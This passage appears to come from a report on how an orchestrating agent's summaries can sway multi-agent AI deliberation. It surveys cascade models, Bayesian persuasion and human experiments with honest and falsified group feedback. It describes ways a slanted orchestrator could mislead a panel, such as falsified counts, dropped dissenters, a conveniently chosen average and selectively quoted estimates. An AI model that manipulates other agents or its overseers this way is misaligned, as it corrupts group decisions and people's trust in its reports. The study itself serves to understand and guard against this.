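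A few extra options may make matters worse. In one of the survey's examples, agents in a queue each choose a number, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the truth, which is either 0 or 1. If p is 0.7 and the only options are 0 and 1, the first agent follows its signal and expects a penalty of 0.3. If it can also answer 0.5, it does so whatever its signal, because the penalty is only 0.25. Every later agent does the same, so the answers reveal nothing about the agents' signals. With five options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. An orchestrator that reduces probability estimates to "for", "against" and "unsure" could therefore hide useful evidence even if it sorts every estimate correctly.

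### Totals and one-sided histories

Some summaries report only the support for an option. The survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in which agents see how many others have adopted an option but not how many rejected it, and don't know their own position in the sequence. Only a cascade of adoption can occur, and in a large population one certainly will, whether or not adopting is right. If agents have some idea of how many others came before them, they can infer from a low adoption count that others rejected the option, so cascades of rejection can also occur.

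The difference matters for how an orchestrator words its summaries. In a panel of five where everyone must choose, agents who read "three agents support release" can infer that two don't. They can't infer this from "several agents support release", or from an exact count if they don't know the size of the panel or if some members may abstain.

Totals also don't show which agents know most. The survey cites Callander and Hörner (2009), who showed that a rational agent should sometimes follow the minority. For example, suppose two uninformed tourists and one local choose a restaurant in turn, and everyone knows that exactly one of them is a local. If the local had gone first, the tourists would have copied that choice. A two-to-one split therefore suggests that the local went later and rejected the majority's choice.

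An agent that still dissents after reading the majority's view may have unusually strong evidence, or may simply be stubborn. If the orchestrator leaves a lone dissenter's view out of a later summary, it may therefore be omitting the best-informed view in the group. Dissent in the first round doesn't support the same inference, because the dissenter has not yet seen what the others think.

### Agents that know how the summary is written

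The false totals above work because the agents believe them. An agent is harder to sway if it knows the orchestrator's policy, meaning which summary the orchestrator would write in each situation. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow derived the limit on how far such an agent can be swayed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

Let μ be the agent's probability that release is right before it reads the summary, and t the probability it needs before it will support release, with μ below t. A rational agent's beliefs after the possible summaries must average out to μ, each weighted by how likely that summary is. Every summary that persuades the agent must raise its belief to at least t. The probability of persuading it, multiplied by t, therefore can't exceed μ, so

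probability of acceptance ≤ μ / t.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. A fully revealing investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it incriminates, even though the judge knows how it works. The proportion convicted equals the limit, 0.3/0.5.

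The same numbers apply to an agent in the cascade model whose own signal favours delay when p is 0.7. The agent gives release a 30% chance of being right and will support it only if that chance reaches 50%. If the agent knows the orchestrator's policy for writing summaries, no policy can get it to support release more than 60% of the time. If it takes summaries at face value, it will support release every time the orchestrator falsely reports that two more of the other agents favour release than delay.

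Under the prosecutor's policy, the informed agent is wrong 30% of the time, the same as if it had ignored the summary and always chosen delay. But the orchestrator has raised the chance that the agent supports release from zero to 60%.

The limit holds only if the agent knows the policy and the orchestrator keeps to it. An agent told only that summaries "may be biased" learns much less, because it doesn't know in which situations the orchestrator would write a different summary. An agent that sees only the finished summary has to guess the policy, and may trust the summary too much or discard an honest one. An agent that knows the orchestrator always recommends release should ignore the recommendation.

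### Laboratory tests

People follow cascades less consistently than the theory predicts. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had groups of six people guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person heard the earlier guesses and privately saw a draw from the urn, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. People earned money for a correct guess.

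Goeree and colleagues compared 45 of these sequences with their own data. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of them, while the theory predicts 99%. People whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose draw agreed with the cascade also went against it, which suggests that some breaks were mistakes. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports another experiment, in which the rule "follow your own signal" explained the results much better than Bayesian reasoning.

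Six choices leave little time for a cascade to collapse. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, with draws that were right either five-ninths or six-ninths of the time. Only 25 sequences had a cascade that lasted to the end. In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had a contrary draw, so later people had good reason to treat the break as evidence. More than 21% of the wrong cascades that broke gave way to right ones, while less than 6% of the right cascades that broke gave way to wrong ones. An invented early vote would probably do less lasting harm in such groups than one would expect from the model's 41%.

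Behaviour was closer to the theory when the evidence was stronger. In one extra session, where draws pointed to the right answer three-quarters of the time, cascades lasted to the end in 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people.

In urn experiments, everyone gets evidence of known quality. Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, instead used questions on subjects such as art, geometry and history, where people can't be sure how much the others know. Laboratory groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions. In one condition, people answered in turn and saw how many earlier participants had chosen each option. In the other, they didn't see anyone else's choices.

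On the 25 questions that most people answered correctly on their own, the majority was right in 160 of 200 cases with the running count and 179 of 200 without it, according to Frey and van de Rijt's appendix. Yet individual answers were more accurate with the count. Copying helped people who would otherwise have been wrong, but it also spread errors through a group, so they no longer cancelled out in the vote.

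The figures also show roughly how much people relied on earlier answers. In the laboratory groups, the odds that the next person chose the correct answer were about twice as high when earlier support for it was 60% instead of 40%. Someone who would choose it half the time at 40% support would choose it about 67% of the time at 60%. The experimenters showed real counts, so this doesn't establish what effect a falsified count would have.

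Larger online groups corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones wrong majorities persisted even in groups of 100. Seeing the count of earlier votes did help on some questions that most people got wrong on their own. In groups of 100, the majority was right on these questions 30% of the time with the count and 9% without it. People answering independently formed wrong majorities most of the time, so a few early correct votes could improve the result. Online groups of 15 showed no such benefit.

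In all these experiments, people chose in turn. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested an arrangement closer to a Delphi panel, in which members revised their answers repeatedly and saw only a summary of the group's answers. It still found substantial social influence.

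## Experiments on people given honest summaries

A panel can change its answer after reading only the true average of its own estimates. Experiments with honest averages therefore show how much an unslanted summary influences a group.

### The Zurich experiment

The "wisdom of crowds" is the tendency of a group's average estimate to lie closer to the truth than most of its members' estimates do. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether it survives when people learn what the others think. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, for 12 sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They gave five estimates in a row for each question. What they saw between estimates depended on the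 condition:

- With no information, they saw only their own previous estimate.
- With aggregated information, they also saw the arithmetic mean of all 12 estimates from the previous round.
- With full information, they saw all 12 estimates from the previous round and a chart of everyone's earlier ones.

Each session used each condition for two of the questions, which gave 24 groups per condition.

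The students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, 0.70 for one within 20%, and 0.35 for one within 40%. All 30 estimates counted, and the students learned the right answer to a question only after their fifth estimate. Nobody could earn more by agreeing with the others or by misleading them, so the students had a financial reason to follow the average only if they thought it was informative.

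The estimates converged in both conditions with feedback. But the groups' collective error, the squared distance between a group's average answer and the truth, did not fall significantly.

Feedback also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of estimates. The researchers ranked the 12 estimates and gave a group 6 points if the truth lay between the sixth and seventh, 5 if it lay between the fifth and eighth, and so on down to zero if it lay outside the range. Feedback lowered this score by about one point. An outsider who consulted the group after the exchange would have found that the estimates agreed more closely but were a worse guide to the truth.

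Meanwhile, the students became more confident. They rated their certainty on a six-point scale after the first and last estimates, and it rose more with feedback than without.

Even the first estimates, made before any feedback, may not have been fully independent. They seemed to vary less in the conditions where students would later receive feedback. The researchers suggest that students who expected others to see their answers may have avoided extreme ones. If so, some students changed their answers because they expected a summary.

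### The diversity prediction theorem

A short identity explains how people can agree more without the group becoming more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues take it from the social scientist Scott Page, who called it the diversity prediction theorem:

collective error = average individual error − diversity.

The average individual error is the mean squared distance between the members' estimates and the truth. Diversity is the variance of the estimates, or their mean squared distance from the group's average. The identity holds for any set of numbers.

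Suppose three people estimate that a repair will take 6, 9 and 15 days, and it actually takes 12. Their average is 10, so the collective error is 2² = 4. The individual squared errors are 36, 9 and 9, with a mean of 18. The squared distances from the average are 16, 1 and 25, with a mean of 14. The difference between these means, 18 − 14 = 4, is the collective error. The table shows what happens if everyone then moves halfway toward the true average each time they read it (λ = 0.5).

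| | Estimates (days) | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any summary | 6, 9, 15 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| After one summary | 8, 9.5, 12.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| After two summaries | 9, 9.75, 11.25 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 4 |

Two honest summaries have cut the average individual error by almost three-quarters. But the group's answer has the same error as before, and the true value is now outside the range of estimates.

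The first published objection to the Zurich study was Farrell's *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), which pointed out that the students' own estimates had improved and linked their higher confidence to the higher rewards that resulted. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered for the original team that, by the theorem, individual error must fall if diversity falls while collective error stays constant. Rauhut also noted that the students had rated their confidence before they learned what they had earned.

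The point about timing doesn't fully answer Farrell. A student who moves toward the average of 12 people can reasonably expect a smaller error without having seen any payment, and so has some reason to feel more confident. The reply's stronger argument is that a decision-maker using the group's answers may see several confident experts with somewhat different estimates and conclude that the truth lies between them. That guess is reasonable in the first round but much worse by the fifth. The original team called the result "collective tunnel vision".

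Whether individual or collective accuracy matters more depends on how a system uses the answers. If each agent acts on its own estimate, the individual improvement Farrell reported is a real benefit. If the system averages the final estimates, as many multi-agent designs do, only the collective error affects the result, and better individual estimates are no evidence that the summary helped.

### Which average the summary reports

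Lorenz and colleagues sent the students the arithmetic mean of the estimates, which is their sum divided by their number, but judged the groups by the geometric mean. The geometric mean of n estimates is the nth root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. It suits questions where people are unsure of the order of magnitude, because an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out.

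The averages differed greatly for the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. Across all sessions, the first estimates had an arithmetic mean of 2,644, a geometric mean of 132 and a median of 130. Most students guessed low, and a few guessed extremely high. On all six questions, the arithmetic mean was too high, while the geometric mean and median were too low.

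The choice of average therefore determines which way an honest summary pulls people's answers. A student who had answered 130 would have had no reason to change it after reading that the median was 130. If the same student had read that the mean was 2,644 and moved 2% of the way toward it, the new answer would have been 180, almost exactly right. Moving 10% of the way would have given 381, about twice the true value. These figures are only illustrative, because each group actually saw the mean of its own 12 estimates.

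In a note to their paper, Lorenz and colleagues concede that the geometric mean might have been a better choice for feedback. They used the arithmetic mean because people know it from daily life, and most participants would have found the geometric mean hard to understand. An orchestrator could choose the arithmetic mean for the same reason, with no intent to mislead. If its system took the median as the group's answer, reporting the mean instead would produce a b of 2,514 inhabitants per square kilometre, even though the summary contained no false statements.

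According to another note, the collective error fell slightly, mainly in the aggregated condition, because of two biases in opposite directions. The arithmetic mean pulled most students' answers upward, and the geometric mean of their answers happened to start a little below the truth. The researchers warn that other questions might produce a different result.

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, turned this explanation into a model. Apart from a small random term, each person's estimate x changes at the rate

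α × (group mean − x) + β × (first estimate − x),

where α is the strength of social influence and β is the person's conviction. In the long run, people in this model behave like the anchored agents of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with a λ of α/(α + β). Their arithmetic mean stays where it started, but their geometric mean rises, because everyone is moving toward a figure that lies above it.

Suppose three people answer 10, 100 and 1,000, which have an arithmetic mean of 370 and a geometric mean of 100. If each is shown the arithmetic mean and moves halfway to it, they answer 190, 235 and 685. The arithmetic mean is still 370, but the geometric mean is now about 313. If the group's answer is its geometric mean, seeing the summary makes that answer much more accurate when the truth is 300, but much less accurate when the truth is 100, which the group originally had exactly right.

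Mavrodiev and colleagues simulated groups of 100 from three starting positions. When the truth was about two and a half times the geometric mean, influence reduced the error at almost every setting. When the truth was 13% below the geometric mean, any influence increased the error. When the truth was about 10% above it, moderate influence helped, but strong influence moved the group's estimate past the truth. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general, since the effect depends on where the group starts.

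They also suggest that someone who roughly knew the crowd's error could strengthen or weaken the influence to improve the result. An orchestrator that did this would be choosing the group's direction, even if every figure it sent were true.

An arithmetic mean also lets a single participant steer the group. Lorenz and colleagues removed four estimates that they called "fun moves". In the aggregated condition, such a move meant entering an incredibly high number to see how far the group's mean would rise. If eleven people answer 130 and the twelfth answers 30,000, the group receives a true average of 2,619, while the median is still 130. The problem is smaller when agents estimate probabilities, because the scale ends at 100%, but costs, delays and numbers of affected users have no such limit.

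### One person at the centre

The students in Zurich had equal access to the group's average. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) compared equal access with an arrangement much closer to an orchestrated discussion. Its 1,040 participants, recruited online, worked in 26 networks of 40. They estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They then revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the mean answer of their neighbours.

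In the 13 decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours. Each of the 13 centralised networks was a star, with one randomly chosen person in the middle. The central person saw the mean of the other 39 answers, and the other 39 saw only the central person's answer. The screens looked the same in both kinds of network, so people in a star could easily mistake one person's guess for an average of several. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

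The table gives the error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of the first estimates. For the stars, it separates cases where the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth from cases where it was on the opposite side.

| Arrangement | Error before | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No social information | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
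| Star, central estimate on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central estimate on the opposite side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Decentralised groups improved in 12 of 13 trials, but the improvement was small enough that a smaller study could easily miss it. The Zurich experiment found no significant improvement, which is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. In the star networks, the group's accuracy depended on which way the randomly chosen person at the centre erred.

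In the star network, as in a summarised deliberation, one participant reads everyone and everyone reads that participant. But the central person passed on their own estimate, while an honest orchestrator passes on the group's. The result therefore shows the danger of an orchestrator that gives its own opinion instead of a summary, a danger the averaging models also predict.

Putting a person with a good record at the center would not have helped much. Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's errors on different kinds of question (0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages). Models may differ more consistently in ability than these volunteers did, but a model's accuracy on one task is still limited evidence of its accuracy on another.

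The decentralised groups improved because people with more accurate estimates revised them less, so those estimates kept more influence. This was true even among people whose estimates were equally far from their neighbours' average. The mechanism fails when the people who are wrong hold firm. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that a group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer the question confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had admitted they were undecided.

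Becker and colleagues also found that people gave their own previous answer an average weight of 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second, which corresponds to λ values of 0.37 and 0.26. The averaging rule for unanchored agents predicts that the mean would have shifted by about 6 points if two successive summaries had each overstated the current mean by 10 points and people had relied on them to the same extent.

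These averages leave out the 17% of first revisions and 19% of second ones in which people moved outside the range between their previous answer and the figure they saw. Dhayalkar's small language models left the corresponding range more often, so linear averaging describes these people somewhat better than it describes those models. Other researchers have measured more directly how far model agents follow one another's views.

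### When unequal influence helps

The case for equal influence is weaker when a few estimates are wildly wrong. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, model the group's final answer as

ω × (one person's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all first estimates),

where ω measures how centralised the influence is, from 0 to 1. They then ask how often this answer is closer to the truth than the plain mean.

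The Swiss population question shows why it often can be. Half the students answered 130 or less, so their errors were at most 184, while the arithmetic mean was wrong by 2,460. Giving a third of the influence to someone who answered 130 would have lowered the group's answer from 2,644 to about 1,806, which is still far too high but closer to the truth. The few people with extremely high answers are unlikely to be in the central position, and whoever is there instead dilutes their effect on the mean.

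Almaatouq and colleagues checked the prediction against four published experiments with 2,885 participants and 687 group estimates. They scored each question by whether a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) or a log-normal one (with a long tail of high values) fitted the first estimates better. Errors were smaller under decentralised influence when the normal distribution fitted better, and under centralised influence when the log-normal did, as was the case for most questions.

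This finding qualifies Becker and colleagues' result, but it is a poor argument for giving an orchestrator more influence. The comparison is with an arithmetic mean, which a single absurd answer can ruin. A median would also protect the group from such answers, without making the result depend on one participant. The evidence comes from a reanalysis, and questions that produce long tails may differ from the others in other ways, such as how much people know about the subject.

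In the data from Becker and colleagues, the type of question affected whether moving toward an honestly reported mean would improve a group's median estimate. When people in the decentralised networks estimated counts and prices, moving the median toward the mean would at first have brought it closer to the truth in 21 of 24 cases. For percentages, it would have done so in 18 of 35 cases, about as often as expected by chance. A designer who tested an orchestrator's mean feedback only on counts and prices might wrongly conclude that it generally improves a group's answer.

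### An average or the answers behind it

Showing people an honest aggregate can do more harm than showing them the individual answers behind it. In a Zurich experiment, students' estimates shifted so that the true value lay closer to the edge of their range, and this shift was larger when students saw only the mean than when they saw all 12 estimates.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) found a similar difference in a much larger experiment, with nearly 2,000 people and 1,000 questions on 50 topics. Participants answered one after another. Some saw the consensus so far (the median for numerical questions and the three most popular answers for the others), some saw the three most recent answers, some saw three answers from the most confident people, and a control group saw no earlier answers. The crowd did worse than the control group only when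 people saw the consensus.

Because Simoiu and colleagues used the median for numerical questions, a few extreme estimates can't explain the harm. A more likely reason is that a single figure hides disagreement. A reader who sees three widely different answers can tell that nobody is sure, but can't tell this from their median alone. But the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because a consensus also draws on many more than three people, and a reader may sensibly give it more weight.

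Reporting the spread along with the average, as Delphi organisers did with the interquartile range, would remove some of this false certainty.

### From figures to written summaries

Adding a relevant fact to a summary can improve a panel's answers, but more statistics may not. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) reports two experiments at RAND with 20 general-knowledge questions. Respondents who received individual percentiles, which show where an answer ranks in the group, did no better than those who received the median and interquartile range. When the experimenters added a relevant fact to those figures, accuracy rose significantly and respondents changed more of their answers.

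The experimenters, not the panel, supplied the fact, so it added to the group's knowledge as well as changing the summary. The result still suggests that whoever writes a summary has more influence through the choice of facts than through the choice of statistics. Dalkey and colleagues chose facts that would help, and did not test summaries that include only the true facts favouring one answer.

Seeing other participants' reasons may help in a similar way. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the groups in Zurich had failed to improve because they received only numbers. They let groups of 8 to 10 students discuss each question in writing for 90 seconds, with everyone's first estimate and confidence on the screen. The students' second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of 16 questions. Students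 who answered twice on their own did not improve significantly on any question.

These figures describe individual accuracy, which also rises when people merely converge, so they don't contradict the finding about collective error. They also don't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the table of estimates. Gürçay and colleagues cite an older Delphi experiment, Best (1974), that tested this more directly. In it, a group that received statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics.

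In Gürçay and colleagues' model of revision, a person's λ depends on how they rate themselves against the group. Someone in a group of ten who expects to do better than seven of the others gives the group's median a weight of 0.3. If the model is right, the wording of a summary could change λ as well as the reported view, for example by making the other participants sound better informed than they are.

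Lorenz and colleagues deliberately prevented their students from persuading one another or claiming expertise, and described the feedback the students received as comparatively mild. They also presumed that people would herd more on matters of opinion, where there is no correct answer, but did not test this. An orchestrator can reintroduce persuasion and authority when it writes that one agent has seen the test results or that another is unsure. Depending on its content, the summary may strengthen the majority's influence or weaken it, for example by including a dissenter's good reason.

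Most of these experiments compare people who received information about others with people who received none. This comparison can show how much people rely on a true figure, but it doesn't measure displacement. To estimate displacement, an experimenter has to alter the summary without changing the participants' first answers, as researchers have done by sending people falsified feedback.

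## Experiments on people given false summaries

Researchers have given Delphi panels false feedback since the early 1970s, and others later planted false signals in website ratings, music charts and estimation tasks. People usually move toward the false signal. How long the shift lasts depends largely on whether they keep seeing false figures or are then shown genuine ones.

### Air Force officers and invented statistics

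The closest human precedent for a dishonest orchestrator is a doctoral experiment at Portland State University in 1977. Two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, all studying for a business degree, took part in a Delphi exercise on thirty factual statements. The experimenter falsified the statistics sent to the first group for fifteen of the statements, and those sent to the second group for the other fifteen.

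Each group could therefore serve as the control for the other. Suppose the first group's answers would have been 2 points higher than the second's without any false feedback, and false feedback adds 10 points. On the first fifteen statements, the first group is misled and its answers are 12 points higher than the second's. On the remaining fifteen, the second group is misled and its answers are 8 points higher than the first's. The average of the two gaps is 10, the effect of the false feedback, because the original difference between the groups cancels out. Giving one group false feedback on every statement couldn't have provided this check.

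The falsified statistics largely succeeded in getting the officers to give the answers the experimenter wanted, and additional rounds made them more effective. A similar exercise with other officers, on value judgments instead of facts, also succeeded.

The effect grew over several rounds, possibly because the officers started each round from their latest answers. In the averaging models, a repeated false figure moves anchored people only once. Anchored officers could have kept moving, though, if the experimenter exaggerated the group's current position anew each round.

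False feedback also affected how far the answers converged and how stable they became. In systems that end a discussion when the answers stop changing, a slanted summary may therefore influence when the discussion ends as well as its result.

The officers who received false statistics became less confident overall, whether they had rated themselves high or low at the start. *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005) found mostly the opposite. In this online experiment at Iowa State University, people with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes and then received a deceptive figure as the group's response. Most tended to move toward it, and the effect grew with repetition. Participants' confidence in their answers mostly rose, so a fall in confidence may not be a reliable warning sign.

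Tolon concluded that expertise in a subject isn't enough to make someone a good Delphi panellist. But a participant who believes that a number combines the estimates of several competent people has good reason to move their own estimate toward it, even after studying the shape carefully. The participants' mistake was to trust the organiser, and a test of their mathematics would not have revealed it.

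In *Delphi Assessment*, a critical review for RAND, Sackman (1974) had already described the agreement that Delphi produces as manipulated group suggestion, not real consensus. The false-feedback experiments support part of this criticism by showing that an organiser can move participants toward a chosen answer, but they don't show that organisers of ordinary Delphi exercises did so.

### One false histogram

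The education researchers Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant ran one of the first trials of false summaries, in a Delphi exercise on goals for the University of Virginia's school of education. They told participants that the group had given a high rating to a goal it had rated low, and the goal's rating then rose.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, followed the effect of a single false report through later rounds. A class of 21 transportation planners used a nine-point scale to rate the importance of nine goals for a proposed two-mile transport link. Between rounds they saw a histogram and the mean of the class's ratings for each goal.

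After the first round, the researchers altered the histogram for one goal, minimising construction and operating costs, so that its mean was much lower. They picked this goal partly because the class seemed to agree about it, and they expected the false histogram to surprise most participants. Ratings moved toward the false mean anyway. The researchers measured change as the net number of people who would have to change their rating to turn one histogram into the next. By this measure, eight of the 21 participants shifted. Ratings for no other goal changed as much, but those for one goal with genuine feedback changed by six.

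The participants then saw the true second-round ratings. According to Scheibe and colleagues, the third-round histogram again looked much like the first, but it was slightly lower and stayed lower. Their stability figures suggest a less complete recovery, because only three people's worth of change took place between the second and third rounds. At least five of the original eight people's worth of change must therefore have remained.

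The mean for the falsified goal fell by only 0.28, from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth. Over the same rounds, the mean for preserving the recreational and social environment rose by 0.90, although the feedback on that goal was genuine. The lasting fall on the falsified goal is therefore too small to distinguish from ordinary drift. This experiment gives better evidence that false feedback influences people immediately than that the effect lasts.

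When honest summaries follow a single false one, the averaging models predict that an unanchored group keeps the whole initial shift, λb, while an anchored group keeps only λ times the remaining shift at each later round. The anchored group's shift therefore falls from λb to λ²b and then λ³b. The table shows the results for b = 10 points.

| Agents | λ | d after the false summary | d after one honest summary | d after two |
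|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unanchored | 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Anchored | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Anchored | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

The planners recovered somewhat, which fits the anchored rule better. The researchers similarly suggest that participants felt free to return to their original position when they saw the group apparently moving toward it. The group had actually moved away from that position, but the false histogram had hidden where the group started.

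A final questionnaire gave another reason to doubt that the participants had really changed their minds. Those who conformed most closely to the majority reported more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback and were less satisfied with the results. Scheibe and colleagues suspected that anonymity may have encouraged some people to give in "only on paper" while keeping their original views.

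The researchers also proposed stopping a Delphi exercise once the histogram changes by less than 15% between rounds, which they took to be normal fluctuation. The falsified goal met this test after the third round, when its histogram had changed by 14%. A system using the same rule would have accepted the answer as settled, even if the false histogram was still influencing it.

### One false vote

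Much larger experiments outside Delphi show how a small false signal can grow. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with a news website where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Some comments received one false up-vote when they appeared, some received one false down-vote, and the rest were controls. Random assignment was essential to separate the influence of earlier votes from the quality of the comment.

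A false up-vote made the first reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. This increase is relative, so if 5% of first readers would otherwise have voted a comment up, about 6.6% would do so after a false up-vote. The extra votes were genuine, and later readers saw them too. By the end, the comments' ratings were 25% higher on average.

Here b is one vote, so d/b is a quarter of the rating the comment would otherwise have received. For a comment that would have ended with 4 votes, the displacement is one vote and d/b is 1, and for one that would have ended with 12, d/b is 3. These examples use the average effect. The effect varied by topic and by whether readers liked or disliked the person whose opinion they saw.

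False down-votes had no such lasting effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, which reviews the experiment, comments given a false down-vote attracted more down-votes than the controls but also more up-votes. Their final ratings were slightly higher than the controls', though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Therefore, d was close to zero when b was −1.

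Readers seem to have corrected unfair criticism but not unearned praise. The passage quoted in the forum post *Meta* shows that they were no more likely to vote down a falsely promoted comment than any other. They could read the comments and judge the quality for themselves, so access to the evidence was not enough to make people correct a false signal.

Muchnik and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to changes of opinion and partly to turnout. A manipulated score brought in more voters, and voters on this site tended to vote up, so the extra turnout reinforced a false up-vote and offset a false down-vote. We can therefore infer less from the asymmetry about panels where every agent must answer, because a summary can't raise turnout there.

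Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, describes the result as path dependence: the outcome depends on early events as well as on a comment's merits. In the threshold model for choices between two options, one false summary could likewise influence the outcome, even if the summaries after it are accurate.

### An upside-down music chart

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested a much larger falsehood in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). Their 12,207 participants visited an online market where they could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. The researchers inverted the download counts, giving the most popular song the least popular song's count, and so on through the list. Later participants' downloads then added to these false counts.

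Most songs went on to do better or worse in line with their false starting positions, so the invented popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people choose the best option over the popular one, others see their choices and have a reason to do the same. The better option's growing support attracts still more people, and it may eventually take the lead.

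The best songs in the music market were able to recover because participants could hear the songs and because the displayed counts recorded their actual choices after the initial inversion. An orchestrator that keeps misreporting the votes removes the second condition. An agent that disagrees may keep its position, but the other agents don't learn of it. The recovery is therefore much weaker evidence about a source that falsifies every round than about one that gives false information only at the start.

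### False estimates among true ones

The experiments on numerical estimates come closest to measuring λ and d directly. Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, asked 180 people to estimate 32 quantities, including city populations and the sizes of extreme geological events. Each person gave an estimate, saw a geometric mean based on one or three earlier participants' answers, and answered again.

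The sequences of answers also contained invented estimates from what the researchers called virtual influencers. These estimates accounted for 0%, 20% or 43% of a sequence, depending on the condition. The participants didn't know the influencers existed.

People kept their first estimate exactly in about 30% of cases, moved part of the way toward the figure they saw in about 61%, and adopted it outright in only about 1%. In most of the remaining cases, they moved past it or in the opposite direction. The researchers divide the distance moved by the distance from the first estimate to the reported figure, measuring both on a logarithmic scale. This fraction is λ, and its average for a single revision is also roughly d/b, provided people rely on false figures as much as on true ones.

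Partial resistance doesn't stop a falsehood from spreading, since people pass on what they have absorbed. Let f be the distance between the false estimates and people's own typical answer, and r the share of false estimates in the sequence. A participant sees a false estimate with probability r and otherwise sees one that the falsehood has already shifted by d. In the long run,

d = λ[r × f + (1 − r) × d],

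which gives

d = λ × r × f / [1 − λ(1 − r)].

Becker and colleagues measured an average λ of 0.37 for first revisions in their networks. At that value, false estimates would shift the group by about 11% of f if they made up 20% of the sequence, and by about 20% of f if they made up 43%. Each false estimate has a modest influence because genuine personal estimates keep entering the sequence. An orchestrator that writes every summary corresponds to r = 1, where the formula gives d = λf.

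Displacement does not always make a group less accurate. People tend to underestimate large quantities, and Jayles and colleagues found that reporting a figure above the true value could improve a group's estimates more than reporting the true value. Suppose a city has 4 million inhabitants, and someone who guesses 1 million moves halfway to the reported figure on a logarithmic scale. That person would answer 2 million if told 4 million, but would give the correct answer of 4 million if told 16 million.

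The researchers could choose a helpful falsehood because they knew the answers. An orchestrator trying to correct its panel usually has only its own opinion of the right answer, and if that opinion is wrong, the same procedure pushes the panel further from the truth.

### True estimates chosen for effect

People also change their answers when the figures they see are all genuine but the organiser has selected them. In *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), 216 students in groups of 12 estimated 36 quantities. Before answering a second time, each student saw between one and eleven estimates from other members. In one condition the researchers picked these at random, and in another they picked the ones closest to the group's median.

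In a third condition, the researchers showed students the group members' estimates closest to a target deliberately set above the group's median. Earlier experiments had shown that the logarithm of the median is typically about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true answer, so the researchers divided the logarithm of the median by 0.9 to get the logarithm of the target. A median of 1 million, for example, would give a target of about 4.6 million. The students were told only that they would see estimates from other participants.

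This selection improved the groups' collective accuracy more than the other two. It also shows how an orchestrator can steer a group by quoting real estimates selectively. By quoting only three of twelve agents, it can present the group's high estimates as its general view. A student who saw all eleven of the other estimates could not be misled in this way.

The students trusted estimates above their own more than estimates below, so overstating a large quantity would probably shift a group further than an equal understatement would. They also followed the estimates less when the estimates disagreed with one another. An orchestrator could therefore increase λ by quoting only agents that gave similar answers, making the group look more certain than it is.

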